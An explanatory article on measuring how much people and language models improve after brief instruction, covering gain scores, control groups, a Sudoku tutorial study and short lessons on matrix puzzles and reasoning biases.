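# How much people and AI models improve from brief instruction

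## What does it mean to measure improvement from brief instruction?

Teachability is how much a learner's performance on a task improves after a fixed, small amount of instruction. The learner may be a person who spends ten minutes on a tutorial, or an AI model that is given a few solved problems before trying a new one. "AI model" here means a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Psychologists began studying how much people gain from help in the first half of the twentieth century. Researchers began studying the same question in language models only in the 2020s, and they adopted much of the psychologists' vocabulary.

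A test taken once cannot measure teachability. Two learners who each get half the answers right receive the same score, even if one would reach 90% after a short explanation and the other would not improve. A tester has to test, teach, and then test again to tell them apart. Psychologists call the single test a static test, and they usually give it under strict rules against helping. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018) point out in *Dynamic assessment* that examiners in intelligence testing typically regard any assistance as a source of error. Testers using the test-teach-test design study the effect of that assistance by measuring the change in score between the first test (the pretest) and the last (the posttest).

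### Kinds of instruction, and where a model receives them

Brief instruction can be a demonstration, an explanation, written rules or feedback. For a puzzle of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", with geometric shapes in place of words, a demonstration is a solved puzzle of the same kind. An explanation gives the reason an answer is right. For example, the triangle in A has shrunk and turned over in B, so the pentagon in C must do the same. Written rules describe the possible changes without referring to any one puzzle. Feedback comes after the learner has tried, and it ranges from the single word "wrong" to a full account of the error.

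Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, use a slightly different classification for models. They group demonstrations, explanations and corrections as learning from an instructor, definitions and rules as learning from concepts, and whatever a model draws from the record of its own earlier attempts as learning from experience. They distinguish these categories by whether the teaching responds to the learner. This matters for measurement because feedback grows with the number of mistakes, while a page of rules is the same length for everyone, so with feedback the weakest learner gets the most teaching unless the experimenter caps it. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues capped it by allowing the learning model a single clarifying question per problem.

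An AI model can learn through its weights or its context. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The context is the text the model is working from at a given moment, including the instructions, the question, any examples, and the conversation so far. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. In-context learning happens when text in the context improves the model's performance without changing the weights. A test is called zero-shot if the prompt contains no examples and few-shot if it contains a few.

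Lessons in the context and lessons in the weights differ most when the conversation ends. A lesson in the context is lost, and the next conversation starts from the same weights and, on average, the same score as before the lesson. The harness (the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do) may save some notes and insert them into the next context, but only the text persists, and the model has to process it again each time. A lesson fine-tuned into the weights stays there for all later conversations with that version of the model, related or not, until more training overwrites it.

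Hu and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment as tests of learning ability. In some, they trained a learner model on a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems, which changes the weights. In others, they put a description of a game's rules and strategies into the prompt before play began. The prompt is closer to a short human lesson, since training on a whole dataset of solutions looks more like a school course. The match is still imperfect, because a person normally remembers some of a ten-minute lesson the next day, while a model needs to be given the prompt again.

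### From Vygotsky to dynamic testing

The idea of scoring learners on what they can do with help goes back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (English translation 2017), he imagines two children who both test at a mental age of seven. Given leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other, with similar help, reaches only the level of seven and a half. On his account, the children have mastered the same amount but differ greatly in what they are about to master. He used the term "zone of proximal development" ("proximate" in the 2017 translation) for the gap between what a child can do alone and with guidance.

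Vygotsky also predicted that what a child can do with help today, it will be able to do alone tomorrow. A posttest checks this because the learner takes it after the help has stopped. In in-context learning, a model may answer a question with three solved examples still in its prompt. The help is available throughout the test, as in an open-book exam, so the score is closer to Vygotsky's "with help" than to an unaided posttest. *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (2025) maps the zones of proximal development of eight models from Meta's LLaMA family on mathematics problems and on judging whether a text is for or against something.

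Psychologists turned Vygotsky's idea into a family of procedures called dynamic testing. *Dynamic Instruction for and Assessment of Developing Expertise in Four Ethnic Groups* (Sternberg, Grigorenko and colleagues, 2007) describes the two common formats. In the "sandwich" format, the teaching comes in one block between a pretest and a posttest. In the "cake" format, the examiner teaches item by item. A learner who fails a puzzle gets a hint, then more explicit ones until they solve it. The cake format measures teachability by the number of hints a learner needed, and it requires no posttest. That count is only accurate if learners get hints only when they should, which can be hard to ensure. In *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, Hendriks, Vogelaar and colleagues (2025) had to discard their hint counts because the software could not reliably distinguish the shapes in patients'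 answers and gave six patients too many hints.

The usefulness of this work in schools is disputed. Elliott and colleagues distinguish dynamic testing, which uses instruction to measure, from dynamic assessment, which uses measurement to decide what help a child should get next. They find that dynamic testing has informed research on how children solve problems but has so far offered little guidance on how to teach a particular child. They also describe a problem with using gain scores as forecasts. If a struggling pupil does well with help but returns to a classroom without it, her potential will probably stay hidden and the forecast will be wrong.

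### Three ways to score a gain

The simplest measure is the raw gain, the score after instruction minus the score before it. A learner who goes from 50% to 62% has a raw gain of 12 points. Raw gains are hard to compare when learners start at different levels, because someone who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points.

The physicist Richard Hake met this problem when he collected results from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. In *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998) he found that courses whose students started with higher scores tended to show smaller raw gains (a correlation of −0.49). He therefore divided the gain by the room for improvement:

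g = (after − before) / (100 − before)

This is the normalised gain, g. It can also be written as 1 − (100 − after) / (100 − before), which shows that g is the share of the original errors that have disappeared. The learner who rises from 50% to 62% eliminates 12 of the original 50 percentage points of error, so g is 0.24. In Hake's data, g had almost no correlation with the starting score (+0.02), but it differed sharply between two styles of teaching. It averaged 0.23 in 14 traditional lecture courses and 0.48 in 48 courses that had students discuss and work through problems in class.

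Later studies disagree about whether g is independent of where learners start. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, examined 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and found a correlation of 0.43 between a course's g and its average pretest score. They conclude that g favours groups that begin ahead. But McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016), in *Normalized gain*, cite a meta-analysis of published physics results that found no such correlation, and Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024), in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*, defend the measure. The safest reading is that g removes the worst of the distortion caused by different starting scores but may leave some, so a comparison of learners with very different starting scores should report those scores too.

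The label "normalised" also needs checking, because papers use it for different measures. Hu and colleagues use it for the score after training divided by the score before, which gives more credit for the same gain in points when the starting score is low, whereas g gives more credit when it is high. A rise from 20% to 32% is a 60% improvement on their measure and a g of 0.15, while a rise from 80% to 92% is a 15% improvement and a g of 0.60. Comparing figures from the two measures can therefore rank learners in the wrong order.

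Education researchers outside physics mostly use an effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (mean after − mean before) / spread

The spread is the standard deviation of individual scores, roughly the typical distance between one learner's score and the average. A d of 0.5 means the average moved by half that distance. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and McKagan and colleagues note that values above 2 are uncommon. The choice between g and d can change a conclusion. When Nissen and colleagues compared men and women in 43 courses, g showed a larger effect for men in 33 courses, while d showed a larger effect for men in 22.

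A more serious problem with using d to compare people and models is that the same gain can produce very different values, depending on whether it is divided by the spread between people or between a model's runs. Suppose a lesson raises a group's average score from 50% to 62%, with a spread of 25 points between people. Their d is 12 / 25 = 0.48, a medium effect. Now suppose a model takes the same test many times, and the same lesson raises its average from 50% to 62%, with a spread of 2 points between runs. Its d is 12 / 2 = 6, far larger than the effects usually reported in education research, even though the group and the model both gained 12 points and have a g of 0.24.

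The two values of d cannot be compared, because one divides by the spread among people (25 points) and the other by the spread among repeated runs of one system (2 points). The run-to-run spread depends heavily on the test's length. If each answer were an independent coin toss, the spread would be 2 points on a test of 625 questions and 1 point on a test of 2,500. Switching to the longer test would therefore double the model's d to 12, although the model had learned nothing more. A longer test would do little to shrink the spread among people, because most of it reflects real differences.

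Researchers can still use the spread between runs to judge whether a 12-point rise could be chance, but raw or normalised gain on the same questions is a better measure of the rise's size. Researchers who want an effect size can divide both gains by the human spread, which gives 0.48 for both the people and the model.

### What a gain has to be compared with

A rise in scores between a test before a lesson and a test after it does not show that the lesson caused the rise. People tend to do better the second time they take a test even if nobody has taught them anything. This retest effect ranges from 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations in the meta-analyses cited in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018). One possible cause is a real growth in ability, but there is better evidence that people are less nervous, know what the test looks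 like, and have picked up tricks that may work only on that test.

The study by Hendriks and colleagues shows how much researchers could miss without a control group. They gave 40 adult psychiatric patients in the Netherlands the same 10-item test of shape analogies twice. Between the tests, one group worked through six more puzzles with up to four hints on each, another did the same puzzles without help, and a third did nothing. The table gives the average number of correct answers, with g and d calculated from the published averages and spreads.

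| Group | Patients | Before | After | Raw gain | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with hints | 14 | 3.07 | 6.64 | 3.57 | 0.52 | 1.06 |
| Puzzles without help | 15 | 3.40 | 6.00 | 2.60 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| No puzzles in between | 11 | 4.73 | 6.91 | 2.18 | 0.41 | 0.84 |

Scores in the top row more than double after a quarter of an hour of teaching, but the patients in the bottom row, who had no practice, also gained 2.18 items from taking the test twice. That leaves 3.57 − 2.18 = 1.39 items for the lesson, or 0.97 if the comparison is with the patients who practised without help. Neither estimate is secure, because the gains did not differ significantly between the groups. A sample of 40 could easily miss a real effect, though, so the result is also weak evidence against the training. The ranking of the two comparison groups depends on the measure. Unaided practice has a higher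 raw gain than no practice but a lower g, because the patients with no practice happened to start higher.

A study needs at least an untaught comparison group. Subtracting that group's improvement from the taught group's removes the retest effect and any other change that would have happened without the lesson. If the lesson includes exercises, some of the remaining improvement may come from practice. Comparing the taught group with one that makes further attempts without teaching removes that benefit too.

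This second comparison is especially important for models. A model in a fresh conversation carries nothing over from the first test, so its retest effect should be zero apart from random variation. Within a single conversation, its first attempt stays in the context, and the model may improve on it by going over the problem again. An experimenter who corrects a model and lets it retry therefore needs to know how often it would have found the right answer if it had only been asked to try again.

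A lesson may help partly because people who get a tutor's attention try harder or concentrate for longer. In the Dutch study, the patients with hints spent an average of 14.5 minutes on the six puzzles and those without help spent 7, so even that comparison mixes the effect of teaching with the effect of extra time. Researchers can control for this by giving a comparison group an irrelevant lesson of equal length. Sternberg and colleagues included such a group in their study of about 1,500 American fourth-graders, in which roughly 450 pupils were to receive the experimental teaching, 600 an irrelevant treatment and 450 no treatment. For a model, the irrelevant lesson should match the real one in length and layout, because a model that loses marks for writing its answers in the wrong form can improve from any example that shows the right form, whatever else the example teaches.

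The posttest also needs new items. Scharfen and colleagues report that scores usually rise more when people retake the identical test, since they can remember answers. The new items must be as hard as the old ones, and in case they aren't, a careful tester gives half the learners one version first and half the other. With models, the test questions or close copies of them may also have been in the training data. The tester must separately choose how similar the new items are to the taught ones. Near-copies test whether the learner retained the lesson, while less similar problems test for transfer, which is applying what was learned to problems unlike those in the lesson.

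The averages before and after instruction should also cover the same learners. McKagan and colleagues describe colleges where up to half the students drop out of a course. The weakest students leave, so the class average rises even if nobody has learned anything. Even with all these controls, a gain shows only that the lesson worked. It takes other tests to tell whether the lesson taught a new skill or got the learner to use one they already had.

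### Ceilings and floors

A test has a ceiling when some learners score so high before the lesson that they have no room left to improve. At least one patient in the group with hints answered all 10 pretest items correctly, so no teaching could have raised that score. If a model gets 96% without instruction and a group of people gets 50%, the people can gain up to 50 points and the model only 4, so we can learn very little from their raw gains about which is easier to teach.

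Normalised gain (g) accounts for how much room a learner has to improve, so a rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 95% both give 0.5. But it becomes erratic close to the maximum score. On a test of 100 questions, a learner who goes from 98 correct to 99 has a g of 0.5, and one who falls from 98 to 96 has a g of −1. If the pretest score is perfect, the formula divides by zero. Cohen's d can also mislead near the maximum, because scores that cluster there are less spread out, and a smaller spread inflates d. Nissen and colleagues warn that floor and ceiling effects often violate the statistical assumptions behind d.

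Floors cause a similar problem at the bottom of the scale. On the five-option tests in Hake's survey, blind guessing earns 20%, so someone can learn a little and still score about the same as a guesser. Experimenters usually guard against this by testing the questions first and keeping those that untaught learners get right about half the time. These will often be different questions for a person and a model, so the experimenter has to choose between giving both the same test and giving both the same room to improve.

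## How quickly do people learn a new kind of puzzle from a short tutorial?

In *Systematic Human Learning and Generalization From a Brief Tutorial With Explanatory Feedback*, Nam and McClelland (2024) followed 271 adults who appeared to be new to Sudoku, a number puzzle, as they tried to learn one of its techniques. Following them puzzle by puzzle showed when they improved as well as how much. About a third learned the technique, most of them within ten practice puzzles. Most of the others settled on guessing between two digits and stayed close to 50% correct.

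### The hidden single puzzle

A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine 3 × 3 boxes. In a finished grid, every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The digits are only labels, so the puzzle involves no arithmetic. Nam and McClelland simplified it by leaving most of the grid empty and asking for the digit in one cell. The grid below follows their pattern. The question mark shows the cell to fill, the letters a to e label the other empty cells in its row, and the dots show empty cells elsewhere.

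```
. . . | . . . | . . .
. . 4 | . . . | . . .
. . . | . 9 . | . . .
------+-------+------
. . . | . . . | . 4 .
8 ? a | 2 b 5 | c d e
. . . | . . . | . . 9
------+-------+------
. . . | . 4 . | . . .
9 . . | . . . | . . .
. . . | . . . | . . .
```

The row must have a 4. It cannot go in c, d or e, because their box already contains a 4. It cannot go in a or b either, because a has a 4 above it in the same column and b has one below it. That leaves only the question mark, so the answer is 4. Sudoku players call this technique the hidden single.

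The tempting wrong answer is 9. The 9s rule out c, d and e in the same way, and the 9 above b rules out b, but a 9 could still go in a, so the question mark could be a 9 but does not have to be. Every puzzle in the study had this structure, though in some the solver worked along a column instead of a row. The correct digit (the target) and the tempting one (the distractor) each appeared three times, so solvers could not tell them apart by counting. Three other digits were already in the row, and the remaining four appeared nowhere in the grid.

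The puzzle is easy to explain but not easy for a beginner, who has to combine the positions of several copies of a digit to tell the target from the distractor. Nam and McClelland rate this as four relations to consider together, on a scale from earlier Sudoku research in which beginners managed an average of 2.8.

### One worked puzzle, 25 for practice and 64 for the test

Nam and McClelland recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. They turned away 1,714 of the 1,985 people who entered the study, for solving a diagnostic puzzle or reporting experience with Sudoku. The remaining 271 were 39 years old on average. The median participant spent 47 minutes on the experiment and earned $9.93, including a bonus for each puzzle solved on the first attempt.

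The tutorial took each learner through one puzzle, with one step of the reasoning per screen. On one screen, for example, the learner read that a purple cell could not contain a 1 because its row already had a 1, and then had to click on that 1. On later screens, the learner checked cells for the distractor number until reaching one where it could still go. Anyone who made a mistake saw an explanation and had to correct the answer before moving on.

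The tutorial demonstrated and explained each step but contained no written rule. Its text referred only to the particular digits and coloured cells on the screen and didn't suggest that the same reasoning would solve other puzzles. Nam and McClelland deliberately left out any such suggestion to see whether learners would generalise from one example by themselves.

In the 25 practice puzzles, the cell to fill was always in the same place, and the target and distractor always came from the same set of four digits. Learners had unlimited time and attempts. After each wrong answer, they saw an explanation of that error. Someone who entered 9 in the grid above would have learned that the 9 might belong in cell a instead. After correcting the answer, they would have seen what ruled out each of the other cells in the row. Learners who answered correctly the first time got no explanation.

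Learners had one attempt and two minutes for each of the 64 test puzzles, and found out only whether they were right or wrong. The puzzles used new digits, swapped rows for columns or moved the cell to fill, in every combination. Only four of the 64 matched the practice puzzles in all these respects.

### When the solvers found the method

Nam and McClelland fitted a learning curve to each person's practice answers and classified people as "solvers" if their predicted accuracy on the 25th puzzle was above 80%. Eighty-eight participants (32%) met this threshold. Few of them are likely to have been lucky guessers, since someone choosing at random between the target and the distractor would have less than a 1% chance of getting at least 75% of the practice puzzles right.

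To estimate when each solver found the method, the researchers built a statistical model with four possible strategies. A solver could pick any digit (right one time in nine), avoid the digits already in the row (one in six), choose between the two digits that appear three times (one in two), or use a valid method (right almost every time). Each strategy produces different errors. A solver who enters a digit that appears nowhere in the grid almost certainly hasn't found the method yet, but one who enters the distractor may have found it and made a mistake.

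Correct answers are harder to interpret because a person guessing between two digits is right half the time. In the fitted model, solvers who had the method chose the target 95.5% of the time and the distractor 4.5%, while solvers still guessing between the two chose each 48.2% of the time. A correct answer therefore roughly doubles the odds that the person has the method rather than guessing (0.955 / 0.482 ≈ 2), and a distractor answer divides those odds by about 11 (0.482 / 0.045). Four correct answers in a row multiply the odds by about 15.

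The model combines this evidence with an estimate of how often solvers changed strategy. Nam and McClelland assumed that nobody goes back to a worse strategy, and they counted each person as having switched at the first puzzle where the probability of using the method passed 50%. The table shows the results, with the numbers of people and the shares of all participants calculated from the published percentages.

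| By practice puzzle | Solvers with the method | Share of the 88 solvers | Share of all 271 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 35.2% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 48 | 54.5% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 70 | 79.5% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 83 | 94.3% | 30.6% |

These dates are estimates, and they shift a little with the cut-off. Nam and McClelland's 2021 preprint of the study, *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, used a cut-off of 60% instead of 50%, which put 48.9% of solvers past the switch by the third puzzle and 93.2% by the tenth. The preprint also compared models of sudden and gradual changes in strategy, and the solvers' answers were about 52 times more likely under a sudden-switch model than under the best gradual model.

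The other 183 people mostly got stuck choosing between the two frequent digits. The model attributed 80% of their answers to this strategy by the end of practice. A solver using it had about a 22% chance of switching to the method on the next puzzle, compared with 0.7% for a non-solver. Part of that difference is circular, because the researchers first sorted people by how well they did and then fitted the model to each group.

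The same sorting also makes the solvers look faster. Someone who found the method on the 20th puzzle would usually have made too many mistakes by then to qualify as a solver, so the definition leaves out many slow learners. The preprint reports 22 non-solvers who later got more than 75% of the test puzzles right. Including them raises the number of successful learners to 110, or 41% of participants, and makes the typical successful learner slower.

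### How well the method transferred

The solvers were as accurate and as fast with digits that had never been the target or distractor in practice as they were with familiar ones.

Switching between rows and columns slowed them down at first, raising their average time on the first 16 test puzzles by about 25%, from 19.6 to 24.5 seconds. Over the last 48 puzzles, the difference shrank to 3.5%. Their accuracy also seemed to dip briefly, to 85% according to the preprint. The dip was small enough to be chance, although a pilot study had found one of similar size.

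Moving the cell that solvers had to fill made them about 8% slower at first and 6% slower later. In the last 48 puzzles, their accuracy was 93% when the cell was moved and 95% when it wasn't. Nam and McClelland suggest this happened because people looked first at the cell they had practised filling. That made sense, since it was still the right cell in a quarter of the test puzzles, far more often than any other.

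This is strong evidence that the solvers had learned more than how to respond to particular digits in particular places. But the same series of eliminations solves every puzzle in the study. Nam and McClelland did not test whether solvers could learn a different Sudoku technique more easily or had become better at any other kind of reasoning.

### Who succeeded

After the test, participants solved one more puzzle and described their method so that someone else could copy it. Two raters independently judged the descriptions. Among people who got this last puzzle right, the raters judged 79% of descriptions from 80 consistent solvers to be valid, compared with 12% from 42 people who had been guessing between two digits. Neither rater found any consistent solver's description clearly invalid, though some were vague.

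Solvers who could state the method also did slightly better on the test. The 60 whose descriptions satisfied both raters got 95.2% of the test puzzles right, and the other 20 got 92.1%. Nam and McClelland had predicted that they would do better, because earlier research had found that people who explain material to themselves understand it better and transfer it more easily. But during practice these 60 had been less accurate than the other 20 (87.3% against 91.8%). Explanations appeared only after errors, so the 60 had probably read more explanations, which could account for some of their later advantage. Some people may also have first put the method into words when the researchers asked, after solving dozens of puzzles.

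Having taken high-school algebra and geometry explained 15% of the variation in how many puzzles people solved, while years of education explained only 3%. Forty people reported taking neither course, and none of them became solvers. If they had succeeded at the same rate as everyone else, about 15 of them would have.

In the preprint, only 44% of people who had taken both algebra and geometry were solvers, so the courses were far from sufficient. The pattern also does not show that the courses caused the success, because people who find abstract reasoning easier may be more likely to take them. Nam and McClelland think that schooling and reasoning ability probably strengthen each other. If the courses did help, the tutorial may have worked partly by bringing out a skill that people had learned at school.

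### What "people learn fast" can mean

Half of the solvers learned the method quickly, by their third practice puzzle, but most participants still had not learned it after a tutorial, 25 practice puzzles with explanations and 64 test puzzles. If every solver scored 95% and everyone else scored 50% by guessing, the average would be 65%, which is far from either group's score. A comparison between people and an AI model on this task would therefore depend heavily on whether the human average included the people who did not learn.

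The proportion who learned could easily be different in another group. The study excluded anyone who solved the diagnostic puzzle, which removed people who already knew Sudoku but may also have removed people quick enough to work it out on the spot. The remaining 271 were probably slower at this kind of reasoning than adults in general. They were also doing paid work online, and they could earn the bonus on half the puzzles by guessing between two digits. A wrong answer in the test meant only a missed bonus and a ten-second wait. Some of the guessers may have been able to learn the method but not interested enough to try.

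In the preprint, Nam and McClelland acknowledge that stating the general rule, as online Sudoku guides often do, might have raised the success rate. However, Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, found that telling people the best strategy for sorting items into categories helped when the categories followed a simple rule, but not when people had to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words. The hidden single technique is easy to put into words, so it is well suited to teaching by explanation.

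A bigger gap in the study is that it had no comparison group that practised without the tutorial. It also had no pretest on hidden single puzzles, so a raw or normalised gain cannot be calculated. None of the 271 had solved the diagnostic puzzle, so probably few already knew the technique. The tutorial probably helped a lot for the 31 solvers who had learned the technique by the first practice puzzle. For those who found it later, the tutorial, the explanations of their errors and the practice itself could all have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The people who ended up guessing between two digits may have gained nothing from the tutorial, since anyone can notice which digits appear most often without it.

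### What the authors concluded about explanations

Nam and McClelland conclude that most of the successful learners probably reasoned in explicit steps and explained the method to themselves. They recommend encouraging AI models to rely on explanations more as people do. For comparison, they trained a neural network designed for Sudoku on the same narrow range of puzzles, without any explanations. It had to process about 100,000 examples, drawn repeatedly from a set of 300 puzzles, and it then failed completely on puzzles with new digits.

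The network failed with new digits because of its design. According to the preprint, it handled new positions and a switch between rows and columns almost perfectly because it was designed to treat all cells alike. When Nam and McClelland changed it to treat all digits alike as well, it also handled new digits. This version could learn from only 25 different puzzles, but it still had to process them 40,000 times in total.

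The experiment compared adults who had years of schooling with an untrained network that learned by changing its weights, so it does not show how well a large language model would do with the tutorial in its prompt. It also does not show how much the explanations helped people, because every participant received them. A direct test would give some learners the same 25 puzzles and tell them only whether each answer was right or wrong. Nam and McClelland predicted in the preprint that most people would then learn far more slowly, if at all, but they did not test this.

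## How far do short lessons raise people's scores on reasoning tests?

Nam and McClelland could not tell how much their Sudoku tutorial helped, because everyone in the study received it. Other psychologists have compared people who had a short lesson with people who did not. Most of the lessons raised scores, by 0.3 to more than 1 standard deviation.

### What people gain without a lesson

People score higher when they take a test a second time, so a lesson is only worth giving if it raises scores by more than retesting alone. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, combined results from 134,436 people and found a retest gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. The gain was larger when people had coaching between the two tests.

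In *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018) analysed 122 studies with up to four sittings and found that scores stopped improving after the third. In *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*, Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) found that scores on tests of working memory, which require people to hold information in mind while using it, rose by 0.28 standard deviations at the second sitting and kept rising up to the fourth.

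Retest gains on a particular test can be much larger than these averages. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026) tested 203 people three times and found that scores rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest. Researchers therefore still need an untaught group, rather than just subtracting a published average from a lesson's before-and-after gain. In several of the experiments below, the taught and untaught groups took the test only once, after the lesson, so the difference between them contains no retest effect.

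### A video on number series

In a number series test, people work out the rule behind a row of numbers and give the next number. In the series 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30, the rule alternates between adding 1 and doubling, so the next number is 31.

Schneider and Sparfeldt (2021), in *How to solve number series items*, randomly assigned 192 trainee teachers to three groups. One watched a 14-minute video on solving number series, one watched a video on a different kind of puzzle, and one studied number series problems without help. On the test that followed, the group taught to solve number series scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than the group that watched the other video, and 0.30 higher than the group that studied alone. Studying the problems alone for the same amount of time therefore produced about a third of the video's benefit.

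The video also taught viewers to take notes by writing the step between neighbouring numbers, such as "+1" or "×2", on the series. In *How to Get Better*, Schneider and Sparfeldt (2021) checked whether these notes explained the gain by re-examining the answer sheets of the two groups that had watched videos. They included only the 110 students who had written at least one such note in each part of the test. Those who had seen the number series video solved 51.5 of the 71 problems on average, compared with 45.8 for the others (d = 0.48), and they wrote notes on more problems (57.5 against 52.9). In a statistical model, the extra notes accounted for 3.4 of the 5.8 extra correct answers.

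That estimate is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.1 answers and nobody assigned students at random to take notes or not. More persistent students may both take more notes and solve more problems. The analysis also dropped 13 of the 65 students in the comparison group but only 5 of the 63 in the taught group, so the remaining students no longer formed two fully random samples. If taking notes does matter, the video may help less in real selection tests, because number series tests often forbid writing on the question sheet.

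### What knowing a rule changes in a matrix puzzle

Lessons on figural matrices have had larger effects. A figural matrix is a 3 × 3 grid of shapes with the last cell empty. The solver fills it by finding the rule that connects the cells in each row. *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video* (Schneider, Becker and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with 112 and 229 students, that compared a video of less than 14 minutes on these rules with an irrelevant video of similar length. The taught students scored at least 1.19 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student did better than about 88% of the untaught ones, compared with 67% for the number series video.

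Matrix tests may be easier to teach because their designers use few rules. *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* (2022) describes a collection of 220 puzzles made from six rules. The puzzle below, written in words instead of drawings, uses one of the harder rules.

| | First cell | Second cell | Third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | circle, cross | cross, square | circle, square |
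| Row 2 | triangle, circle | circle, star | triangle, star |
| Row 3 | cross, square | square, star | ? |

Someone who has never seen a matrix puzzle might first try adding the shapes in the first two cells. In row 1 that gives a circle, a cross and a square, but the third cell has no cross. Subtracting the second cell's shapes from the first cell's leaves only a circle, which is also wrong. The solver has to think of another rule, and may run out of time or patience before finding one.

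Someone who has had a lesson on four common rules has only two left to check. Under the "intersection" rule, the third cell keeps only the shapes that appear in both of the others, which in row 1 would be the cross. Under "single element addition", shapes that appear in both cells cancel out and the rest remain. This correctly gives a circle and a square in row 1 and a triangle and a star in row 2. In row 3 the two squares cancel, so the answer is a cross and a star. The lesson helps because the person can test a few known rules instead of searching for an unknown one. Number series rely on arithmetic that everyone has learned at school, so a video can probably add less.

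### Why teaching two rules worked better than teaching four

In *Test Preparation in Figural Matrices Tests*, Krautter, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) investigated which rules are worth teaching. They randomly assigned 287 people, most of them well educated, to learn no rules, two easy rules (addition and subtraction), two hard rules (intersection and single element addition) or all four. Everyone then attempted 26 online puzzles that used nearly three rules each on average. The researchers scored each rule separately, so people could earn partial credit on a puzzle. The table shows each group's median and 25th-percentile scores.

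| Rules taught | People | Weakest quarter scored below | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 57% | 88% |
| Two easy rules | 68 | 69% | 88% |
| All four rules | 67 | 80% | 92% |
| Two hard rules | 78 | 89% | 95% |

The lessons made little difference to the median score, because the typical untaught person already scored close to the maximum. Lower scorers had more room to improve. A quarter of the untaught people scored below 57%, while a quarter of those who learned the hard rules scored below 89%. The lesson probably helped most with people who would otherwise have struggled.

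The group that learned only the hard rules did significantly better than every other group, including the one that learned all four rules. Krautter and colleagues suggest that people who learned all four paid less attention to the two they needed most. The hard-rules group also scored higher than the untaught group on the easy rules, which it hadn't been taught (a median of 95% against 89%). In a puzzle that mixes rules, a solver who can account for the shapes that follow a hard rule has fewer shapes left to work out. Learning the easy rules made no significant difference, perhaps because most of these people could work them out for themselves. Krautter and colleagues expect that weaker solvers might benefit from learning them.

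### Short training against reasoning errors

Other researchers use short lessons for debiasing, which means training people out of predictable mistakes. The best-known example of such a mistake comes from a problem in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked the ball's price, many people say 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

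Another common mistake is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is. Suppose a group contains 996 writers and 4 construction workers, and a person picked at random from it is strong. Many people guess that this person is a construction worker, although the group has 249 times as many writers. People who commit the conjunction fallacy judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

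In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested 147 French speakers on all three kinds of problem. Between a pretest and a posttest, everyone worked on three more problems of each kind. After each one, the taught group read a few sentences that gave the correct answer and explained without algebra why the tempting answer was wrong, while the other group read nothing.

Participants answered each test problem twice. They had 3 to 8 seconds for the first answer, depending on the kind of problem, while also remembering a pattern of dots, which left little capacity for careful thought. They had unlimited time for the second. The table gives the average percentage correct.

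| Group | Quick answer, before | Quick answer, after | Slow answer, before | Slow answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations (70 people) | 37.8 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 84.2 |
| Practice only (77 people) | 32.8 | 39.2 | 42.8 | 44.2 |

On the slow answers, the taught group gained 32.7 points and the other group 1.4. The difference of 31.3 points is about 1.2 times the spread of the pretest scores, so nine short explanations had roughly as large an effect as the matrix video. The taught group eliminated two thirds of its original errors (a normalised gain of 0.67). Its quick answers improved even more, which suggests that people did not have to stop and correct themselves. On a typical task, though, about 16% of the taught participants still got most problems wrong.

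To check whether such training only teaches people to distrust the obvious answer, Franiatte and colleagues included problems where that answer was right, such as guessing the job of a strong person drawn from a group of mostly construction workers. Accuracy on these problems stayed at around 90%.

### Does the training carry over to other problems?

Franiatte and colleagues tested people on new problems of the kinds they had taught. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) set a harder test in an experiment with 3,667 people in the UK. Their training used three questions, on base-rate neglect and two other errors, and their test used five problems of kinds not covered in the training, including the bat-and-ball problem and the conjunction fallacy. One version of the training gave only the correct answers. A longer version, which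 took about five minutes, also explained each error and asked people to write four sentences on what they had learned.

People without training got an average of 2.2 of the five problems right. The average was 2.7 with the short version of the training (d = 0.31) and 3.2 with the long one (d = 0.58). Extra effort alone is unlikely to explain these gains, because neither forcing people to wait 20 seconds before answering nor telling them to rely on reason made a difference, and paying them for correct answers had a smaller effect (d = 0.18).

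The training did carry over to new problems, but the benefit may be limited to trick questions. All five test problems had a tempting wrong answer, as did the three training questions. People may have learned to expect a trick, especially since the trained groups saw an instruction on every test screen to pause and reconsider their first answer. Isler and Yilmaz included no ordinary problems, so they could not check whether expecting a trick made people worse at those.

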